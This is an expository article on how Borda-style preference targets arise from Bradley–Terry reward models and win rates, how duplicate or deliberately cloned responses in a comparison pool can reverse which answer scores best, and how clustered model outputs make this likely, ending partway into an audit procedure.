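# Duplicate Responses and Strategic Annotators in Borda-Style Preference Targets

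## What a Borda-style target is and how comparisons produce it

A Borda-style target is an objective for training or evaluating a language model that ranks answers by how often people prefer them to other answers. It is named after the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the late 18th century. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. The candidate with the most points wins. A developer can use a Borda-style target without intending to, because the standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a reward produces Borda's ranking, and a win rate against a fixed opponent is also a Borda score.

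### Labels, reward models and the comparison pool

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust its behaviour with human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels. Developers train a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a number, to predict the labels. They then tune the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They use a reward model because annotators can label only a sparse sample of pairs, while tuning requires a score for any text the language model might produce.

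The usual choice is a Bradley–Terry reward model, which predicts each comparison from the difference between two rewards:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards are each predicted to win half of their comparisons with each other. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it is predicted to win about 73% of the time. Training sets the rewards to the values that make the observed labels most likely.

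This formula describes a single noisy judge, but real annotators disagree with one another, so a single number per response has to combine their differing preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain all the annotators' comparisons combined.

The labels also depend on which responses the annotators saw. The comparison pool is the set or distribution of responses with which a given response is compared. When a fixed model supplies the pool, that model is called the reference policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) breaks a preference dataset into a source of prompts, two sources of responses and the annotators' choices. The developer picks everything except the annotators' choices, so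 the pool is a design decision even when nobody treats it as one. In existing open datasets, both responses often come from the same model.

### The Borda score, with an example

Fix a prompt. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, with a tie counting one half for each side, and D(z) for the probability that a draw from the comparison pool gives z. The Borda score of y is

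s(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z), summed over all z in the pool.

The Borda-style score of a response y is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random draw from the pool. If the draw is y itself, it counts as a tie. Because every win for one response is a loss for another, the pool-weighted average of all the scores is always one half.

Rank points and pairwise wins carry the same information, as Borda knew. The Mathematical Association of America recounts his demonstration that, with three candidates, a candidate's point total equals its votes in the two head-to-head contests plus the number of voters. In his illustration, 21 voters gave the candidates 16, 21 and 26 pairwise votes, so their totals were 37, 42 and 47 points. Conventions differ on whether last place earns one point or none, but on complete ballots this choice changes every candidate's total by the same amount.

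Now take twenty annotators and three responses, A, B and C.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Twelve of the twenty put A above B, so the rate is 0.60. The same twelve put A above C, so that rate is also 0.60. Fifteen put B above C, so the rate is 0.75. With a uniform pool, where each response has probability one third, the scores are as follows.

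| Response | Rate against A | Rate against B | Rate against C | Borda points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 23 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 13 | 0.383 |

The points column counts two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. The score column is the points divided by twenty, plus the half point for the self-tie, all divided by three.

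A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response in head-to-head comparisons. Such a response need not exist, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even when one exists, another response can have a higher Borda score. Here A wins by both measures, but it leads the Borda count by only one point. Twelve of the twenty annotators rank A first, but the other eight rank it last, while B gets nine second places. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours breadth of acceptability, and they report the standing complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

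### Why a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula mentions Borda, and the link takes a short calculation. Suppose that the developer knows P(y ≻ z) for every pair, draws both members of each pair independently from D, and may give every response in the pool any reward at all. The quantity that training minimises is then

L(r) = − Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all y and z.

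Differentiate with respect to the reward of one response y. Terms in which y wins push its reward up and terms in which it loses push it down, and together they come to

D(y) · Σ D(z) · (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)), summed over z.

At a minimum this is zero. Dividing by D(y) and moving P to the other side leaves

s(y) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), so we can write it as f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

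Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the last step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They note that it was rediscovered several times, each time under the assumption that the preference probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry formula. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the one above, which drops that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF as Theorem 3.1.

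The fit matches each response's average win rate, but it can mispredict every individual pair, as it does in the example. With the reward of C set to zero, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.696 for B and 0.766 for A. They predict that A beats B at a rate of 0.517, A beats C at 0.683 and B beats C at 0.667, while the true rates are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75. Each prediction is off by 0.083, and each response's two errors cancel in its average win rate. Finding that a reward model mispredicts particular pairs is therefore not evidence against the equivalence.

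Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on a synthetic case in which the Borda score and average utility rank responses differently. Responses are numbers a between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at 2a and the other half at zero. Average utility therefore equals a for every response, and the best response by that measure is 1. However, a response at 0.79 has a Borda score of about 0.89, while a response at 0.9 scores only 0.50 because half the population puts it at the bottom. The rewards they learned from comparisons closely matched the Borda score and differed from average utility.

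Each annotator contributes a response's standing within the pool, roughly its percentile, so the target does not reflect how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave this information out, even though it matters a great deal to low-income students.

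### What the equivalence assumes

The calculation used population probabilities, but real datasets hold a finite number of labels from whichever annotators happened to be working. More labels reduce the sampling error but don't correct for a biased set of annotators, whose preferences define a different P. Some pipelines also replace the labels on each pair with the majority verdict before training, which turns 0.60 into 1. Halpern and colleagues point out that the target is then the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so the Borda results no longer apply.

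The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A neural network shares parameters across responses, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other, which a Borda score can never do. The theorem doesn't establish how far a large network strays from the solution with independent rewards, so that has to be measured. If the pool never produces a response y, D(y) is zero, the condition on r(y) disappears, and the network's reward for y is extrapolation.

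The proof assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, and this is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. If a pipeline mostly pairs some responses with weak opponents and others with strong ones, each response has its own version of f, and the proof's final comparison of rewards is no longer valid. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs, which changes the voting rule that training implements. Gölz and colleagues show that when the two responses in a pair are correlated, RLHF with a limit on drift from the starting model can in principle achieve only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available average utility.

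If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so no finite rewards minimize it. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every response beats every other at least once in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead add a small penalty on the squared rewards. With pairs drawn uniformly, the penalty only adds another increasing function of r(y) to the condition for the minimum, so the rewards still rank responses by Borda score.

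### Win rates and leaderboards

A win rate gets to the same place without a reward model. To measure a policy π against a reference policy, draw one response from each and ask how often annotators prefer the one from π. With the reference policy as the comparison pool, this is

W(π) = Σ π(y) · s(y), summed over y,

the average Borda score of what π produces. Maximising it without further constraint puts all the probability on the response with the highest score. No Bradley–Terry assumption enters, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes: it is enough to know the preference probabilities for the pairs that can arise. Zhang and Ranganath also consider variants that transform each preference probability before averaging, for instance into log-odds. Those are not Borda scores in general, and an auditor should check which kind a pipeline optimises.

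Some methods compute the score explicitly. The "Borda Best-of-N" procedure in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N responses from a reference policy and uses a preference model to compute each one's Borda score. Its win rates on three datasets were close to those of the paper's game-theoretic methods. Public leaderboards use Borda-style scores for evaluation. Sites such as LMArena show users two anonymous answers, collect votes and fit a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) treat the resulting table as a Borda count in which the other models are the comparison pool.

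In RLHF proper, the model's behaviour depends on the drift penalty as well as the score. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal solution, tuning multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(β·r(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The multipliers therefore follow the order of the Borda scores, but a response with the top score can remain rare if it was very unlikely at the outset. Small gaps in reward can also have large effects when the penalty is weak. In the example, the gap of 0.07 between A and B doubles A's probability relative to B's when β is 10, and multiplies it by more than 30 when β is 50.

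Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution in the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse. Stanford makes the stronger claim that DPO raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the derivation supports only the ordering. Even the ordering holds only at the optimum, not during training, since Zhang and Ranganath show that improving the DPO loss need not improve the win rate.

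### When the pool decides the winner

If annotators' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, responses would have the same Borda ranking in any pool. P(y ≻ z) would equal σ(r(y) − r(z)), so a response with a higher r would beat every opponent more often and have a higher Borda score. Zhang and Ranganath prove a similar result for win rates, showing that under the Bradley–Terry assumption a single solution is best against all reference distributions.

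The twenty annotators' preferences do not fit the formula. Odds of 1.5 for A over B and 3 for B over C would imply odds of 4.5 for A over C, a win rate of 0.82, but the actual rate is 0.60. Although A usually beats B, B beats C more often than A does, so which one scores higher depends on how much of the pool consists of C. On a uniform pool, A leads by 0.017.

Two things could affect that lead. The pool might contain C twice, which should be harmless under the requirement voting theorists call independence of clones. Or some of the eight annotators who rank A last might notice how narrow the lead is and label against their own preferences to overturn it.

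## How duplicate responses change which answer scores best

In the example of the twenty annotators, A leads B by 0.017 when the pool contains one copy each of A, B and C. Adding a second copy of C puts B ahead, even though no annotator has changed their opinion. Voting theorists described this kind of reversal long before reward models existed, and the requirement called independence of clones would rule it out.

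### Independence of clones

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against Michelle and nominating Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, as a third candidate. The two friends split their supporters' votes, and Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Most people would like a voting rule that prevents this trick from working, and the paper sets out what such a rule must do.

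Two or more candidates, but not all of them, are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or tied with any of them. A rule has independence of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the clone set wins, or whether any particular candidate outside the set wins. Removing a clone may still change which clone wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that this can matter a good deal, since voters may clearly prefer one clone to the rest.

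The class election used plurality voting, which counts only first choices, so similar candidates take votes from each other. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, and duplicates distort it in a different way. Adding a copy of a response gives every existing response one more opponent, which changes how much each kind of opponent counts toward the score. If most annotators rank the copy just below the original, the original also gains extra wins.

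Duplicates arise much more easily in preference data than in elections for public office, where every extra candidate is a person who has to agree to stand. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's samples for a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which appears in many paraphrased, reordered, shorter or longer versions. The number of versions that reach the pool reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. A pipeline can find and merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle.

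### How copies reweight the opponents

With two copies of C, the pool has four members and each has probability one quarter. The copies have the same win rates and tie with each other.

| Response | Rate against A | Rate against B | Rate against each C | Score with one C | Score with two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
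| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.383 | 0.413 |

Every response is now compared with C twice as often relative to the others. That helps B more than A, because B beats C at a rate of 0.75 and A at 0.60. In Borda points, A gains one point from each of the 12 annotators who rank it above C, and B gains one from each of 15, so A goes from leading 24 to 23 to trailing 36 to 38. A is still the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to B and to either copy of C.

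The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards follow the scores. With the second copy in the pool and C's reward still set to zero, A's reward falls from 0.766 to about 0.678 and B's rises from 0.696 to about 0.785. At β = 50, where the original rewards strongly favoured A, the new rewards multiply B's probability relative to A's by about 200.

A short calculation gives the amount of duplication that a lead can withstand. Suppose that a response a leads another response b by Δ on the current pool, and that b's win rate against some response c is higher than a's by d. Now add copies of c until a share e of all draws goes to the added copies, with everything already in the pool shrinking in proportion. The score of any response y becomes

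s′(y) = (1 − e) · s(y) + e · P(y ≻ c),

so a's lead over b becomes (1 − e) · Δ − e · d. The order reverses once

e > Δ / (Δ + d).

In the example, Δ is 1/60 and d is 0.15, so the threshold is an extra weight of 10 percent, which raises C from 33 percent of the pool to 40 percent. Adding one copy of C to a pool of three raises its share to 50 percent, well past the threshold. In a pool of thirty samples, ten of each response, A still scores slightly higher than B after three extra copies of C, but B scores higher after a fourth.

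A developer therefore can't judge how safe a ranking is from the lead alone. With a lead of 0.017, A would stay ahead of B under any amount of duplication if it did at least as well as B against every opponent, because no c would then have a positive d. This condition holds when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A larger lead can still fall quickly if the runner-up beats one common type of response much more often than the leader does.

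Tideman's own counterexample for the Borda count also works by reweighting. It has 48 voters and five candidates, v, w, x, y and z, where v and w are clones. Each candidate's score is the sum of its majority margins, which gives the same ranking as the usual Borda count. Without w on the ballot, x wins with 14, and y has 0. Both v and w beat x by 33 votes to 15 but lose to y by 31 to 17. Adding w therefore counts x's loss and y's win a second time, so x drops to −4 and y rises to 14. Neither x nor y is a clone, and voters split almost evenly between v and w, 25 to 23.

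A very small increase in one response's share of the pool can change which response scores best. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), half the users value responses X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Each user chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. When X and Y are equally common in the pool, raising the share of Z from 2 percent to 4 percent moves X ahead of Y. Without Z, Y leads X by 0.0021 in score, but X beats Z 57.5 percent of the time and Y beats Z 52.0 percent of the time, so the order reverses when Z reaches about 3.7 percent of the pool. Users value Y at 5 on average and X at 4.5, so adding a few copies of Z makes the target favour the response they value less.

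Shirali and colleagues stress that more labels do not prevent the reversal, which happens even with unlimited data covering every response. Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't prevent it either. Direct preference optimisation leads to the same ranking, and identity preference optimisation uses the Borda score as its objective.

To see how often reweighting could matter for real opinions, the same researchers estimated how much different groups of respondents value each option in 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They then computed Borda scores under different pools. Moving away from a uniform pool could change the ranking on 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option on 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the pool's weight was enough. No pool changes the order on the other 80 percent of questions,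 which means each higher-ranked option does at least as well as the lower-ranked ones against every opponent.

I would not carry these percentages over to language models.

The options are short survey answers, and the win rates come from a fitted model of each group's tastes. The search could move weight onto any mix of options, whereas duplicates add weight only to the answers that a model happens to repeat.

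### How copies can lift the original

Suppose 100 annotators rank two responses, A and B. Sixty prefer A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Then suppose we add B2, a slightly worse version of B that every annotator ranks just below B.

| Annotators | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, B2, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

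B wins by 20 points, although 60 annotators prefer A to both versions of B. Adding B2 gives A 60 points, one from each annotator who ranks A above B2. B gains 100 because everyone ranks it above B2. Tideman opens by noting this weakness: a candidate's relative Borda score improves when the ballot includes another candidate whom all voters rank immediately below. Overturning a larger majority takes more copies. If 90 of the 100 annotators preferred A, B would need nine inferior versions of itself on the ballot to win.

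The reversal depends on annotators agreeing about which version is better. Suppose instead that B and its copies tie. Let w be the share of annotators who prefer A to B, let p be A's share of the pool, and let B and its copies make up the rest. Then

s(A) = p/2 + (1 − p) · w

s(B) = p · (1 − w) + (1 − p)/2

and the difference between them is w − 1/2, whatever the value of p. With only two distinct answers, tied duplicates can't reverse the order, however many there are. The duplicates of C could do so in the earlier example only because C was a third answer, against which A and B had different win rates.

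Annotators' preferences between near-duplicates usually fall between an even split and unanimity. If a share q of annotators prefers B to each of its k copies, B overtakes A once k · q > (k + 2) · w − 1. With w at 0.60 and q at 0.70, B ties A with two copies and overtakes it with three. If q is no higher than w, B cannot overtake A with any number of copies.

How much this matters for text depends on how annotators react to small differences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, argue that Tideman's definition does not carry over to preference data, which consist of pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings. They define an exact clone as a response with the same features as an existing one, so that every annotator values the two equally. They also assume that an annotator's valuation changes gradually with the features and that noisy choices between responses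 follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under those assumptions, near-duplicates split their comparisons almost evenly. For B to be chosen over its copy at a rate of 0.70, or the reverse, their rewards would have to differ by about 0.85, which is a large difference for responses that differ by one adjective. The lift therefore fades as the copies get closer to the original, while the reweighting of opponents does not shrink.

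However, annotators who reliably notice a typo, or an automated judge that always returns the same verdict on a given pair, can turn a trivial difference into a win rate near 1. In those cases, B scores higher when compared with a slightly damaged copy of itself than with a perfect one.

### Copies among opponents and copies among candidates

In an election, the candidates are also each other's opponents. A training pipeline can separate these roles, so that the candidates are the responses the trained model might produce and the opponents are the responses in the comparison pool.

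When responses are scored by win rate against a fixed reference policy, duplicates affect the scores of other responses only if the reference policy produces them. The score s(y) is an average over that policy's responses, so it stays the same if the model being trained starts producing fifty new phrasings of B. Each new phrasing gets its own score. B2 would raise B's score only if the reference policy produced B2.

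Reward-model training usually doesn't separate candidates from opponents in this way, because the pipeline compares the sampled responses with one another. An extra sample of C is therefore both another candidate and another opponent. The same is true of leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. Berker and colleagues note that someone could enter a second version of a model there, fine-tuned only slightly differently.

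Duplicating a response in the pool of opponents has the same effect as raising its sampling weight. Exact duplicates have identical win rates, so their terms in the Borda score add up and only their combined probability matters. For example, a pool of A, B, C and C gives the same scores as a pool of A, B and C with weights of one quarter, one quarter and one half. Similarly, if a reference policy gives C a total probability of 40 percent, the scores are the same whether it always uses the same words for C or spreads that probability over a hundred equivalent wordings.

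The number of wordings matters when a pipeline gives each distinct string the same weight. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one always in the same words and the other in a hundred different ways. If the developer removes repeated strings and samples uniformly from what is left, the first answer has one entry and the second has a hundred. Removing exact copies therefore makes the second answer a hundred times as likely to be sampled as the first.

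A pool can also have this problem without containing any text twice, because a reference policy that strongly favours one answer affects the scores exactly as duplicates would. A 50 percent share for C may be right if the developer wants the pool to represent the answers that users currently receive, but it is probably an accident of sampling if the pool is supposed to represent the range of possible answers.

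Duplicates that appear only among the candidates are mostly harmless. Equivalent wordings have equal rewards, so ideal tuning scales their starting probabilities by the same factor, and splitting an answer into more wordings leaves its total probability unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues point out that when near-duplicates also enter the comparison pool, they can change both the rewards of individual responses and the total probability that the tuned model gives to a group of similar ones.

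### Why fitted reward models are not robust to near-duplicates

Exact independence is too narrow a requirement for generated text, because two samples seldom match word for word. Procaccia and colleagues replace it with robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. Distance could be measured between text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a passage's content.

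This condition is stronger than Tideman's because it protects every reward, not only the identity of the winner. It applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population. With few labels, the new comparisons a duplicate adds may legitimately shift the estimates.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty on squared rewards does not have this property. The proof is a counterexample with three types of annotator.

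| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 30% | c, a, b |
| 30% | b, c, a |

The annotators are slightly noisy. Each picks the higher of two neighbours in their ranking about 91 percent of the time, and prefers their first choice to their last about 99 percent of the time. Overall, a beats b with rate 0.64, b beats c with rate 0.64, and c beats a with rate 0.55, so the majorities form a cycle. Each total below is the sum of a response's win rates, including one half for its tie with itself.

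| Response | Total with one c | Total with two |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c moves b ahead of a. Fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, so the rewards of a and b must also change places, and at least one of them must move by some definite amount. For any δ smaller than that amount, no ε can satisfy the definition, because the copy lies at distance zero from the original and is therefore within every ε. By the threshold formula, the order in this example reverses once the added copies reach about 14 percent of the pool, and a single copy adds 25 percent.

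The failure already occurs at distance zero, so requiring near-duplicates to be very close doesn't prevent it. A larger dataset doesn't prevent it either, because the proof already uses exact win rates. In the theorem, each response has its own reward, whereas a neural network tends to give similar texts similar rewards. That helps with the first half of the definition, keeping the copy's reward close to its neighbour's. But the extra copies still add terms to the training loss, and those terms shift the other rewards.

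Procaccia and colleagues tested this with neural networks and the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained a standard reward model on a dataset of comparisons, and another on a version with additional near-duplicates. Descriptions centred on romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but adding the near-duplicates put descriptions centred on art first. The averages stayed roughly the same when the fit gave less weight to responses in crowded regions.

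The experiment is closer to practice in one respect, because each response appears in only one comparison, as often happens when a model generates fresh responses for every annotator. But it covers a single prompt, and a language model supplied the preferences. The researchers say that it does not show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply by topic. The theorem likewise proves only that some populations of annotators produce reversals, not how many do.

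### Cloning on purpose

The examples so far involve accidental duplication, but someone who controls the comparison pool could add copies deliberately. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko study this as a campaign strategy in *Cloning in Elections* (2011). A manipulator replaces candidates with groups of clones, and each voter ranks a group's members consecutively, in an order that the manipulator may or may not be able to predict. The strategy succeeds if the manipulator's favourite, or one of its clones, is among the winners.

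Under the Borda count, cloning can make any losing candidate win if the voters order the clones conveniently, unless there is a rival that every voter prefers to that candidate. The proof copies the candidate and has every voter rank the copies in the same order, as with B and B2. Each added copy then gives the top version one point from every voter, while a rival gains a point only from the voters who rank it above the candidate. For each rival that is ahead, the number of extra copies needed is its lead in points divided by the number of voters who prefer the candidate to that rival, rounded up. The largest of these numbers is the total needed.

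With the twenty annotators, adding inferior copies of C can make even C win, although it loses to A by 12 to 8 and to B by 15 to 5. Without copies, C has 13 points, against 24 for A and 23 for B. With two copies, C and B tie at 53 points and A has 48. Elkind and colleagues count a tie for first place as a success. With a third copy, C wins outright with 73 points, against 68 for B and 60 for A.

A manipulator who can't predict how voters will order the copies has a harder task. With an even number of voters, copying only the favourite can't guarantee that it wins if a rival with a higher score also beats or ties the favourite head to head. The reason is the same as in the calculation with tied duplicates, where copying B could not put B ahead of A.

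Copying a third candidate avoids this difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, three voters rank a, c, b, d and one ranks d, c, b, a, so a scores 9 points and c scores 8. Replacing b with three clones raises a to 15 and c to 16, whatever order the voters put the clones in. Each extra copy of b adds four points to c but only three to a, because all four voters rank c above b and only three rank a above b.

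In a comparison pool, this attack is easy to carry out and hard to notice. Someone who wants B to beat A can add paraphrases of the response against which B's advantage over A is largest, in this case C. Neither A nor B needs to change, and every label can be honest, so a check for careless or dishonest annotators would find nothing wrong. Adding a paraphrase is also far easier than recruiting a human candidate. Berker and colleagues make the same observation about votes on drafts of a document, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate of an existing draft.

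Computational difficulty offers little protection against cloning. Elkind and colleagues prove that finding a successful cloning plan within a budget is NP-hard for the Borda count when some candidates cost more to clone than others, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. But if every clone costs the same and the manipulator can count on a favorable ordering of the clones, finding the cheapest plan takes only linear time. A prompt with a handful of distinct answers, all easy to paraphrase, is very different from the hard cases in the proof.

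There is a limit to how bad the resulting winner can be, at least under one common model of annotators. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that voters produce rankings from them with Plackett–Luce noise, an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to full rankings. A parameter η, at least 1, measures how closely rankings follow utilities. With a very large number of voters, the best candidate's average utility is at most

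η · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

times that of the Borda winner. The number of candidates does not appear in this bound, so adding more copies cannot weaken it. For η = 1, the winner has at least 46 percent of the best available average utility. The guarantee falls to about 20 percent for η = 5 and 10 percent for η = 10, and earlier work by Gölz and colleagues shows that for large η it can't be much better. The more reliably annotators express their preferences, the less this bound constrains someone who is choosing what to copy.

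## Finding duplicates in a comparison pool and measuring their effect

In the example of the twenty annotators, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 40 percent of the comparison pool. In a real pool, nearly all the responses are worded differently, so someone has to decide which ones are versions of the same answer before anyone can measure that answer's share.

### Why samples pile up on a few answers

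A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and many token sequences express the same idea. Asked for a metaphor about time, a model might put 80 percent of its probability on comparing time to a river, spread over thousands of sentences that are each rare. Ten samples would then include about eight river metaphors, but probably no two identical strings. Responses can also share a style while differing in content. For example, a model that nearly always opens with a summary and continues in bullet points will do so whatever it recommends.

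Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, does not reliably prevent duplicate responses. It can change the wording without changing the answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values that the responses expressed.

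Preference training probably makes the clustering worse. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which stronger optimisation towards a reward concentrates a model's probability on a few high-reward outputs. A pool sampled from a model trained this way is therefore likely to contain many similar responses from the start.

Filtering then changes the size of each cluster. Suppose two answers each make up half the samples, and a quality filter keeps 90 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. The first answer now makes up 75 percent of the pool. Removing near-identical strings can shift the shares in the opposite direction, towards the answers with the most distinct wordings.

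### How strongly model outputs cluster

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot logs for every model they tested, and reported 25 models in detail. They converted the responses to embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average among one model's 50 responses to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of the Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page. A pool drawn from several models can therefore still be repetitive.

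A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of near-repetition than it seems, because two texts can reach it by sharing a topic, a length and a chatty tone, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but noted that this was not a matched baseline, since such pairs mostly answer different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the original responses to measure pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Some clustering remains under this stricter comparison, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

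Counting ideas directly shows duplication more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model record what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. A sculptor was next at 18.4 percent, and many other images appeared less often. The shares overlap because some responses offered several images. The river's share was 90.2 percent in the original study's responses. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the river's shares are near the top of the range. Still, they are about twice the share at which C reverses the order of A and B.

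Neither of these studies had human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human answers with those of 23 models across 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 among one model's responses and 0.657 among people answering the same prompts. This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets repeated samples from one model against answers from different people, but most pairs of different models were also more alike than pairs of people. The exception was Basque, where the human answers clustered more tightly.

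In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted distinct answers instead of measuring distances. Over ten samples per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers, Claude 3 Opus 2.0, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B 6.7. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may differ. But the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found.

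A pool with many similar responses tends to lack other kinds. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to express different values, and then had 21 models answer the same prompts. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of individual participants' preferences. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, the set included one expressing traditional values 15 percent of the time on average, and one stressing economic and physical security 30 percent of the time. For a Borda-style target, missing responses are a separate problem from duplicates, and reweighting can't fix it because a response that never enters the pool has no win rates to reweight.

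There is less evidence from preference datasets themselves. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open datasets, ran an independent reward model over the labelled pairs in HelpSteer and found that the model's rankings often differed from the labels. It attributes this partly to near-identical completions. If that is right, many comparisons in the dataset are between nearly identical responses.

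Nobody has established how often duplicates change the rankings in production reward models. A reversal like the one involving C requires an answer with many duplicates, a runner-up that does better against that answer than the leader does, and a lead small enough for the duplicates to overturn. The clustering studies measure only the duplication, but a developer can check all three conditions in a particular pipeline.

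### An audit in five steps

Auditors should choose the prompts before looking at any scores, because reporting only the most striking prompt will mislead, as the time metaphor did. They should then fix the pool as the responses that remain after all filtering, with the sampling weights the training code gives them, and record the model, temperature and filters that produced them.

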